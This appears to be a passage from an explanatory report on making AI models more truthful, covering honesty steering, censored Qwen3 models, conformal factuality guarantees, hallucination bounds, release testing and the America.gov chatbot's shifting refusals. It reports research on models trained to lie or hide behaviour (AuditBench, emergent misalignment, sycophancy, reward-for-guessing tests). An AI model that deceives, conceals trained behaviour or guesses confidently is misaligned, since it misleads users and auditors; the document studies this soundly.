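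Uniform steering moves every token by the same amount, including tokens that needed no correction. In the two-number example, the length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a token's position along v is (h · v)/5. The truthful average lies at 7.8, the untruthful average at 2.8, and the midpoint between them at 5.3. Herbster and colleagues compared uniform steering with two methods that act only on tokens below a boundary like this midpoint. One moves them to a target among the truthful examples (here 7.8), and the other reflects them to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

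| Position before steering | Same push for every token (a = 1) | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, clearly untruthful | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 5.1, just below the boundary | 10.1 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 7.0, already truthful | 12.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Uniform steering pushes the last token to 12.0, far beyond any value in the truthful examples. The next table shows each method's effect on Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the researchers' own summary of the work. The middle column is the score on the MASK benchmark. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the unsteered model's on ordinary requests, so 50% means no loss of quality.

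| Method | MASK honesty score | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% |
| Same push for every token | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Move to target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Reflect | 75.5% | about 42% |

The method with the best honesty score did as much damage as uniform steering. On this model, activity during ordinary tasks lay near or just below the boundary, like the token at 5.1, so moving it all the way to the target was a large, unnecessary change. Reflection barely moved this activity. A provider would probably accept an honesty score a few points lower to avoid answers that people would reject nine times out of ten.

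The honesty gains are large, but the MASK score counts evasive answers as not lying. Steering could therefore also raise the score by making the model evasive, as ITI made Llama 2 vague.

An honest model can still misbehave in other ways. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment and lowered its MASK honesty score to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4%, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2%.

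The choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. *AuditBench* (2026) tests whether investigators can uncover behaviour that researchers have trained a model to hide, and one of its tools is an honesty direction. *AuditBench* computes this direction separately for each model, using answers to prompts that ask the model to be honest or deceptive, and adds it at every token. According to *Restoring model alignment*, investigators uncovered the hidden behaviour 35 to 39% of the time with that tool, 42 to 44% without any steering, and 83 to 91% with the new direction. Herbster and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so a replication by another group would be useful.

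### Editing a stored fact

None of these directions contains the date 31 May, but a provider can try to write the date into the weights. Fact editing finds the weights that most influence how the model completes a sentence such as "The form is due on", then calculates a small change that makes "31 May" the most likely ending while altering other completions as little as possible. An edited model may give the new date when asked directly but still answer that filing on 15 June is fine, because that answer draws on other weights. The edit can also spread the new date to other forms, and many successive edits can interfere with each other and degrade the model. A slower alternative is to fine-tune the model on invented documents that all treat the new fact as true. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 study which found that this sometimes, but not always, implants a genuine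 belief. Adding a page to the search index is much simpler for a date that may change again next year.

### Four methods on censored questions

To compare steering with prompts and retraining, researchers need to test them on the same model and questions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with two open models from the Chinese Qwen3 family. The models' developer trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often answer questions about these subjects falsely but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the facts.

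The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They then collected more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, and had a different model verify them. Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. A judge model rated each answer and recorded which reference facts it mentioned, omitted or contradicted.

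Four of the methods are ones that a provider could use in an ordinary assistant.

- An honesty prompt. The best one for the larger model began "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information."
- Worked examples. The input began with 16 TruthfulQA questions and the model's own correct answers to them.
- Honesty fine-tuning. The training examples showed a model answering honestly although its system prompt encouraged deception, or admitting to an earlier deception. None of them concerned the censored subjects.
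- Steering. The researchers took the difference of the means from 306 pairs of texts and tuned the layer and the strength on the 10 spare questions.

The worked examples and the fine-tuning increased truthful answers more reliably than the honesty prompt or steering did. Fine-tuning had its greatest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, where it raised the share of reference facts the model revealed from 26% to 73%. This measure pools ten answers to each question and counts a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it, so a user who asks once would see fewer of these facts. The effect of the honesty prompt depended heavily on the model. The study also tried several ways of getting around the chat format or the model's refusals. Some worked very well, but these methods are better suited to auditors than to an assistant's everyday answers.

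No method removed all the false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues also tried the worked examples on three much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B. All three scored below 30% for honesty on these questions, and the examples raised their scores significantly and reduced both lies and refusals. They did not test fine-tuning or steering on these models because of their size, so the ranking of the four methods comes from tests on two fairly small models.

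It's less clear whether the successful methods made the models more honest. Worked examples helped even when they were ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness, and fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped somewhat. (Training on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the model less honest.) The most likely explanation is that a long input or further training partly disables the censorship, whatever the examples contain. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a result that fits this explanation. Models were trained on examples with either true or false labels, then tested on the same 90 questions, and their answers changed equally in both cases.

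Honesty data still did better than ordinary chat data in Casademunt and colleagues' tests, so its content probably has some effect. But a provider shouldn't expect the same gain on an assistant that has no censorship to disable.

### Two other comparisons

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty methods using 32 models that were dishonest in various ways. Fine-tuning raised the honesty rate from 27% to 52%. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly summary of research, adding certain prompts to the fine-tuned model raised the rate further to 65%. Steering did worse than simple prompts and fine-tuning.

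*Restoring model alignment* reports that steering cut the dishonesty rate by roughly 15% in that comparison. Fine-tuning cut it by about a third, from 73% to 48%, and by about half with the prompts added. Herbster and colleagues report a cut of about 60% on MASK with their own steering direction. They attribute the earlier, weaker steering result to poorly chosen examples and the wrong layer. That could be right, and the AuditBench result supports it. But they used a different model and a different test, so their result doesn't show that good steering beats good fine-tuning.

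Ren and colleagues tested two remedies on their own benchmark, using two versions of Llama 2. The first was a sentence at the start of the system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers. The second was related to steering. The researchers computed the difference in the model's internal activity between honest and dishonest prompts, then trained a small set of added weights so that the model would produce the more honest activity by itself.

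| Increase in honesty score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty prompt | 12.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Training towards honest activity | 6.6 points | 13.1 points |

The prompt worked better on the smaller model and the training worked better on the larger one, but both models still lied in some cases. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are mainly useful as an early sign that neither method is enough.

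Detailed prompts can also beat steering on behaviour other than honesty. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B divide money between itself and a partner, and measured how strongly it showed four traits, such as concern for the partner's welfare. The average score was about 0.25 with no intervention, 0.55 with the better version of IDEEA, and 0.53 with a prompt that merely named the trait. A prompt that also explained how someone with the trait decides scored 0.73. The researchers treat this result as an artificial upper limit because the prompt reveals the criteria, but a provider could use such a prompt.

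For sycophancy, training may again be the better choice. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a Google study in which researchers trained models to give the same answer with and without a misleading remark from the user. On one test, this raised the share of answers not swayed by the remark from about 73% to 90% without reducing accuracy. In another study, researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then used the difference between their weights to adjust the model. This raised the share of correct answers under misleading cues from 66% to 76% while preserving general accuracy. Steering the model's internal activity to a similar extent made it less accurate.

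The comparisons favour fine-tuning on honest answers and adding a good prompt. Worked examples are a strong alternative for a provider that can't retrain the model. If 16 examples take 1,600 tokens in total, including them in 100 million requests adds 160 billion input tokens. That costs $160,000 at $1 per million tokens, or about $16,000 with caching. The evidence on steering conflicts, and the best results, though impressive, come from one group and two models.

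Anthropic's result also depends on whether its models had true beliefs to hide. A model trained to say the sky is green may now represent it as green. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to misbehave in such ways, and found only limited evidence of a hidden true belief in most of them. No honesty method can recover a belief that training has replaced, so tests on these models may make every method look weaker than it is. The censored Qwen models are better test cases in this respect, because they sometimes give the correct answer unaided.

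All of these tests except the money game measure whether a model will report information it already has. They cover only one of the four causes of a false answer and part of a second, which is instructions that push the model towards a falsehood. None of the methods would help a model give a tax deadline it had never seen.

### Who can use steering, and what it costs

Steering requires access to the model's internal activity while it runs. The provider has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. A business that uses a closed model through an API normally doesn't, so it has to rely on prompts, retrieval, and whatever fine-tuning the provider offers. An outside auditor needs the provider's permission to get this access to a closed model.

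Adding a direction takes very little computation. At one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, it takes 8,192 additions per token, while the model itself uses about 140 billion operations. Checking each token's position before adding the direction roughly triples the 8,192, which is still negligible. Collecting the examples also takes fairly little effort, since Herbster and colleagues used only 50 scenarios.

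Most of the effort in steering goes into finding settings that work. Honesty steering worked best around layer 26 of 80 on Llama 3.3 70B and around layer 32 of 64 on Qwen3.6 27B. Trying 80 layers at five strengths on 100 questions means generating and judging 40,000 answers, and the provider has to do this again for each new model. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering's reliability, also reports failed checks and effects that varied by model.

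Steering too strongly damages the text. In longer conversations, uniform steering made the model repeat phrases within and between its replies, a fault that tests with single questions would mostly miss. The two selective methods caused much less repetition. Steering can also affect behaviour unrelated to its target. *Restoring model alignment* cites research in which even harmless steering made it easier to get forbidden answers from models, so a provider would have to repeat its safety tests as well as its accuracy tests.

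Herbster and colleagues have not yet tried their methods on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest open models are of this type. They are about 90% confident that steering works very well for audits before release, where there is time to adjust it to each model. They are about 40% confident that it can run permanently in a released assistant without retuning for each deployment.

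## What can be guaranteed about the truth of answers

Prompts, filters, training and steering can all make false answers rarer, but a provider may want to promise something definite, such as "fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong". Some promises of this sort are possible, but each depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a busy service. Researchers have proved that other such promises can't be kept.

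### A rule about a string

The strongest guarantee comes from an ordinary program that checks each reply before the user sees it. If the program deletes the characters "30 June" wherever they occur, no user will read them, as long as the program works and every reply passes through it. Some replies can bypass the check. For example, OpenAI's blocks on people's names covered its consumer apps but not its programming interface.

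The guarantee covers only those exact characters. "June 30" would still get through, and a reply without the forbidden date may give another wrong one, such as 15 July. A stricter program could let through only replies from an approved list, but any false replies on that list would also get through.

### What a clean test shows

To promise anything about truth, the provider has to check answers. Suppose it draws 3,000 answers at random from real use, checks them all and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, this is

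0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

An assistant with an error rate of 0.1% or more would therefore get through this test without an error less than 5% of the time. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If a test of n answers finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence is about 3/n. The last column of the table is based on $4 per answer, roughly what it costs to have a professional check a short biography.

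| Answers checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors still possible in 10 million answers | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | $1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | $12,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | $120,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | $12 million |

Few assistants would pass such a test. One that is wrong 2% of the time will make about 60 errors in 3,000 answers, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 2.5%.

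The limit applies only if users keep asking the kinds of questions that were in the test. Suppose the provider tests in April, and in May the tax office changes several rules. If 1% of questions are now about those rules and the assistant answers 20% of those questions wrongly, those errors alone give an overall error rate of 0.2%, twice the limit. The assistant must also stay the same, so a new system prompt or a change in the search index requires a new test.

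Testing many versions also weakens the result. If a provider tests 20 versions that each have an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes without an error. Releasing that version and quoting its error-free result would be misleading, even though every number in the report was correct.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for attaching error limits to the output of any model. It lets the provider choose an error rate first and then shorten the answers until they meet it, whereas a test measures the assistant as it is. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to GPT-4, a model from 2023, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

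One method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score. The best way to score claims was to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how often each claim reappeared. The method then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and has a model join the rest into a new answer.

The researchers set the threshold using calibration answers, whose claims people have already labelled true or false. For each answer, they find the lowest safe threshold, meaning that no false claim is kept at that threshold or any higher one. Suppose an answer contains three claims: the form can be filed online (score 0.9, true), it is due on 30 June (0.7, false), and there is a fine for filing late (0.5, true). Its lowest safe threshold is just above 0.7, which removes both the false date and the true claim about the fine.

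With n calibration answers and an error allowance of α, the provider sorts the n safe thresholds from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 calibration answers and an allowance of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest safe threshold becomes the threshold for all new answers.

This works because, if a new question comes from the same source as the 99, the unknown safe threshold for its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the provider's threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the answer. No other assumption is needed, so the guarantee holds for any model and any way of scoring claims, even random scores, although those would delete far more true claims.

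Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. Random draws from a single pool of questions satisfy it, but questions from before and after a rule change don't. For example, the calibration answers might date from when the tax deadline was 30 June, so the claim "30 June" was true and had a high score. After the tax office moves the deadline, the model still gives that claim a high score, so the filter leaves it in even though it is now false.

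The number of calibration answers also limits what a provider can promise. An allowance of 1% requires at least 99 of them, and an allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee is an average over questions. If 90% of questions are easy and 4% of their answers still contain a false claim, the remaining 10% can have a failure rate of 64% without breaking the guarantee, because 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64% = 10%. A user who asks only those harder questions would get answers free of false claims 36% of the time, not the promised 90%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) found that filtered answers were in practice substantially less likely to be correct on some kinds of subject than on others. Its remedy, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises it, is a calibration method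 whose guarantee holds both overall and within groups of prompts, though someone has to choose the groups.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration answers. A provider normally has one set and keeps using the same threshold. With 99 calibration answers, the true rate for that threshold will typically be within about three points of 90%.

The table shows approximately what answers lost through the deletions in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used 50 questions of each type. An answer counts as correct only if it contains no false claims.

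| Type of question | Correct answers, before → after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of people | 25% → 80% | About half |
| Questions people had typed into Google | 78% → 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% → 90% | About a tenth |

The filter removed the date of birth and three supposed nominations for a literary award from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept the name of the newspaper he wrote for. It removed everything from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

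An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as correct. Suppose that out of 100 filtered answers, 40 are empty, 50 contain only true claims and 10 contain an error. The provider has kept its promise of 90% correct answers, but only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers are correct, or 83%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on newer open models that had been given a document containing the answer. When they required a high rate of correct answers, many outputs became empty or useless. The guarantee also failed when the questions differed from the calibration set or when the researchers added distracting material. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

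The proof also assumes that joining the surviving claims adds nothing, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model doing the rewriting may invent new claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains that treating claims separately suits biographies better than arguments, because a step in an argument is little use without the steps it depends on. An extension of the method keeps or deletes connected steps together, but it requires information about which steps depend on which.

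Some later methods offer a weaker guarantee under a similar name. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, limits the average share of false claims in an answer. Under a 10% limit, every ten-claim answer could still contain one false claim.

### A lower limit on hallucination

Other results put a limit on how good a model can be. The best known, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

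Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 documents that each state one person's birthday. Famous people's birthdays appear in several documents, but 200 of the documents state a birthday that appears in no other. A document picked at random therefore has a 20% chance of stating a birthday that the other 999 lack. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new documents from the same source will state a birthday that the training data lacks. A model that imitates the source well will also state such birthdays about 20% of the time. Because the training data doesn't contain the right dates for these people, and there are 364 wrong dates for each person, nearly all of those statements will be false.

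Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones. Calibration here concerns how often the model generates a statement, not how confident it is in an answer. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration.

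The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that the world doesn't change, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it really is, so real models should do worse. But the last one means the result doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers. Facts that appear many times don't add to the bound either, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent the titles of well-known books. It also doesn't explain the wrong tax deadline, since thousands of documents gave the old date and the error arose because the world changed.

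Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, and it is badly calibrated in this special sense because its output hardly resembles real text. The same paper extends the bound to models that answer prompts and whose training text sometimes contains "I don't know". Such a model has to abstain more often than its training text does to avoid the bound, and training with a reward for abstaining can make it do so.

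The paper also gives a more general reason for errors. Any model that generates text can be used to test whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Apart from correction terms like the ones above, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the error rate of this test. Where the data contains no pattern to learn, the test is wrong nearly half the time, so nearly everything the model generates is false.

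Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under the main assumptions of Kalai and Vempala, almost any model that generates statements from outside its training data will hallucinate, whether or not it is well calibrated. Suppose there are a million unseen statements, of which at most a thousand are true. If a model produces unseen statements 5% of the time, then on average at least 4.995% of its output will be false. The abstaining program avoids hallucination because it never generates new statements about the world.

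The argument again depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model trained on the sentence "The form is due on 31 May" answers "You have until the end of May", its answer is true and probably a new sentence. Real models can often distinguish likely statements from unlikely ones, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output may allow it to produce new statements with fewer hallucinations. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead derives hallucination from a model's limited memory.

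### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could in principle remove most of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. But the usual tests discourage this because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know", so guessing can only improve the model's score, however unsure it is.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 more right and 36 wrong, and scores 64, so it ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. A language model marks several of these tests, and it may accept a confident wrong answer as correct. Even with search, a model still gains by guessing when it finds nothing useful.

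The argument is about test scores and sets no minimum rate of hallucination. Applying it to real assistants requires assuming that developers train or select models for high scores on such tests. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how many hallucinations result. A developer can avoid the problem by penalising wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the popular tests themselves to do this and to state the penalty in their instructions, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison.

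### When a detector needs examples of errors

If a model can't avoid false statements, a provider might hope to detect them all automatically. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible in principle. The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements, but is not told which one is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each one it receives, it must decide whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer is always correct.

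Detecting a model's hallucinations from true statements alone has been proved to be exactly as hard as using those statements to identify the real world from a list of possible ones, which earlier work had shown to be impossible for most lists. Suppose, for example, that true statements have the form "permit number 57 is valid", and either every number is valid or only those up to some unknown limit. A model asserts that all numbers are valid, which is a hallucination if there is a limit. Seeing valid permits up to 1,000, or up to any higher number, doesn't tell the detector whether there is one. A detector that settles on "no limit" may be wrong. One that suspects a limit whenever no higher number has appeared for a while can be wrong again and again, because a higher number can always turn up later.

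One statement labelled false, such as "permit number 1,001 is not valid", settles the question immediately. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector given labelled examples of both true and false statements can always detect hallucination eventually. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear among them.

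"Eventually" may be a very long time. If the detector finds that the model would produce a statement labelled false, that proves the model hallucinates. Until then, such a statement could still turn up. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, and whether the result still holds if some labels are wrong. The theorem is also about whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is false, so it doesn't rule out practical detectors, which look for disagreement between repeated answers or compare claims with documents. Sometimes a true statement also provides the false examples. A form has only one deadline, so if a page gives it as 31 May, every other date is wrong.

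### Who decides what is true

Except for the rule about a string, every guarantee here depends on someone or something that labels statements as true. In a test, a marker that misses errors makes the limit too low. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with the consensus of human markers on 50 samples of financial text. The detector missed 1.1% of the most obvious hallucinations, but 46.6% of the errors in a category that involved checking the size of figures. If a marker that catches 53.4% of errors finds none in 3,000 answers, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.1%/0.534 ≈ 0.19%, which allows about 19,000 errors in 10 million answers instead of 10,000.

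Human markers also disagree. Their agreement on claims that the financial texts only implied was 0.451, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Conformal methods can use labels from any source, including experts, paid crowd workers and automatic checkers. They guarantee only that the source would approve the filtered answer. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research, so they labelled the claims themselves. Chen and colleagues used the small model GPT-5 nano, after comparing its labels with people's. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows labels from an automatic model that checks whether a reference text supports a claim. If that text is last year's tax guidance, a provider could correctly calculate a 90% guarantee for answers that give the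 wrong deadline.

The proofs assume perfect labels, so the problem doesn't arise. In Das and Srivastava's framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data can contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a statement is true by definition if it appears there and a hallucination otherwise.

On disputed questions, the answer can depend on how people label claims. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the first two as correct. "The new deadline is unfair to small businesses" would count as correct because it is an opinion. If they had counted subjective claims as incorrect, the filter would have learned to remove it. Two panels with different politics could label the same claims about immigration or taxation differently. If a provider calibrated one filter on each panel's labels, both filters would meet their 90% guarantee,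 even if their answers contradicted each other.

More data won't resolve such a conflict, because the panels disagree about what counts as correct. A provider can limit its guarantee to claims on which labellers with different views agree, and publish how often they disagreed and what instructions they followed. For other claims, the assistant can report who holds which view. Both panels could check, for example, whether a business association called the deadline unfair.

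## Testing, releasing, undoing and disclosing a change

However a provider changes an assistant, it has to test the new version and decide how many users get it at first, how staff will notice a fault, and how much to tell the public.

### The stages of a release

Suppose a provider has retrained its tax assistant to abstain more often. The provider first runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of questions with known answers. The set should include questions the change is meant to fix, as well as checks on what it should leave alone, such as the deadlines for other forms, questions that assume something false, and long conversations in which the user insists on a wrong date. Whenever a fault appears in real use, staff add a question that would have revealed it.

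Next, the provider gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares the answers they get with the answers everyone else gets. The choice has to be random because volunteers tend to ask different questions from other people. If nothing looks wrong, the provider raises the share in steps, say to 5%, 25% and then 100%. During this gradual rollout, staff watch the refusal rate, complaints and the results of automatic checks, and they keep the old version ready for a rollback.

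Starting with a small release limits the damage. If a service gives 10 million answers a day and the new version adds two false answers per 100, a day at 1% release produces 2,000 extra false answers, compared with 200,000 at full release.

### How many answers a test needs

Small changes in accuracy are hard to detect. To compare an old error rate p₁ with a new one p₂, the provider needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

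answers from each version. The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, which means that two equally good versions will appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 6%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,146,

or roughly 8,100 answers per version.

| Rise in the error rate | Answers needed from each version |
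|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,100 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 |
| 5% to 5.1% | 752,000 |

At 10 million answers a day, 1% of users generate 8,100 answers in about two hours, but checking them takes far longer. Having people check 8,100 answers from each version at $4 per answer would cost about $65,000, and the test would still miss one in five real rises.

An automatic checker costs less, but its mistakes make the difference between versions harder to detect. Suppose it flags 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones. It would flag 8.75% of the old version's answers and 9.5% of the new one's, so the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.75. Detecting that gap takes about 23,000 answers per version.

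A comparison on fixed questions needs fewer of them because both versions answer the same ones. Suppose the new version gets 2% of all the questions wrong where the old one was right, and 1% right where the old one was wrong. The error rate again rises by one point, but only the 3% of questions on which the versions differ affect the comparison, so the provider needs about 7.84 × 0.03/0.01² ≈ 2,350 questions. However, a fixed set can reveal only the faults its writers thought to look for.

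Checking the results repeatedly also causes false alarms. If staff run the test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of answers in advance and testing only once, or by using a stricter threshold at each check.

### Why user ratings don't measure truth

User ratings cost almost nothing and arrive in large numbers, but they can miss false answers. Most people who ask when a form is due don't know the date. If the assistant clearly and politely gives them the wrong one, they have no reason to complain until a fine arrives weeks later, and few will then go back to the conversation to click thumbs-down.

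Ratings from people who do have an opinion can favour a false answer. Suppose the deadline has just moved, and 200 users still think it is 30 June while 50 know it is now 31 May. If each group approves of the answer it expects, the false answer gets 200 approvals and the true one gets 50. More ratings would only make this result more certain. Ratings can still show whether users find replies clear or rude, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 showed the risk of letting favourable user reactions decide a release.

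### Three faults in Claude

Even a provider with full access to its system can struggle to find out why answers have got worse. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic denied doing so and attributed the decline to three separate faults that overlapped in time. None involved retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt.

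The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A user whose request went to the wrong kind of server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

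The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers using Google's chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third fault was introduced the same day, when new code for picking the next token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

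Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried its changes on small groups first. The benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Such a fault is hard to detect when it affects few requests, as the sample-size formula shows. If misrouted requests had an error rate of 20% (an invented figure) instead of 5%, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate by only 0.12 points. Detecting that rise would take about 520,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after. If 16% of requests were affected, the rise would be 2.4 points, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough. Anthropic has since added more sensitive tests and runs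 quality checks continuously on the live service, where a routing fault can show up.

### Undoing a change

Rolling back is easiest when the provider stores each release's weights, system prompt, filters and search settings together. Otherwise, it could end up running the old model with the new prompt, a combination nobody has tested. Restoring a prompt takes minutes. Restoring old weights takes longer because the provider has to load them onto many servers while people are using the service. OpenAI took about a day to do this with GPT-4o.

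A rollback also removes the good parts of an update. If the sentence about 31 May arrived in the same release as a faulty filter, restoring the previous release brings back the wrong date, 30 June. Releasing changes separately avoids this and makes a fault easier to trace, but it takes longer and can miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined. A rollback also can't reach people who have already written down the wrong date, which requires a public notice or a message to the affected users.

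### America.gov, 29 and 30 September 2026

President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the US government, on Tuesday 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, runs it. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites.

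Those websites contradict the president on many subjects. Associated Press reporters got answers that widespread fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars a third term, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported that, while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to decline "political questions", including whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

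The refusals went beyond elections. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that on Tuesday morning the chatbot used official price data to contradict Trump's claim that groceries had become much cheaper. That afternoon it refused the same question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again. But Marc Elias, a lawyer and prominent opponent of Trump's election policies, was still getting answers about Trump's attacks on voting on Tuesday afternoon, according to *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* in his newsletter, Democracy Docket.

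On Wednesday the answers varied from person to person. At about 9:15 a.m. the Axios reporter Avery Lotz asked who had won the 2020 election and was told, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." A colleague in Arkansas got the correct result (Lotz, 2026, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*). By the time Lotz published that afternoon, the chatbot was telling her, too, that Joe Biden had won.

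Reports also conflict on inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found that on Wednesday the chatbot no longer answered a question about whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP asked about the same claim that day and got a plain "No" with official figures.

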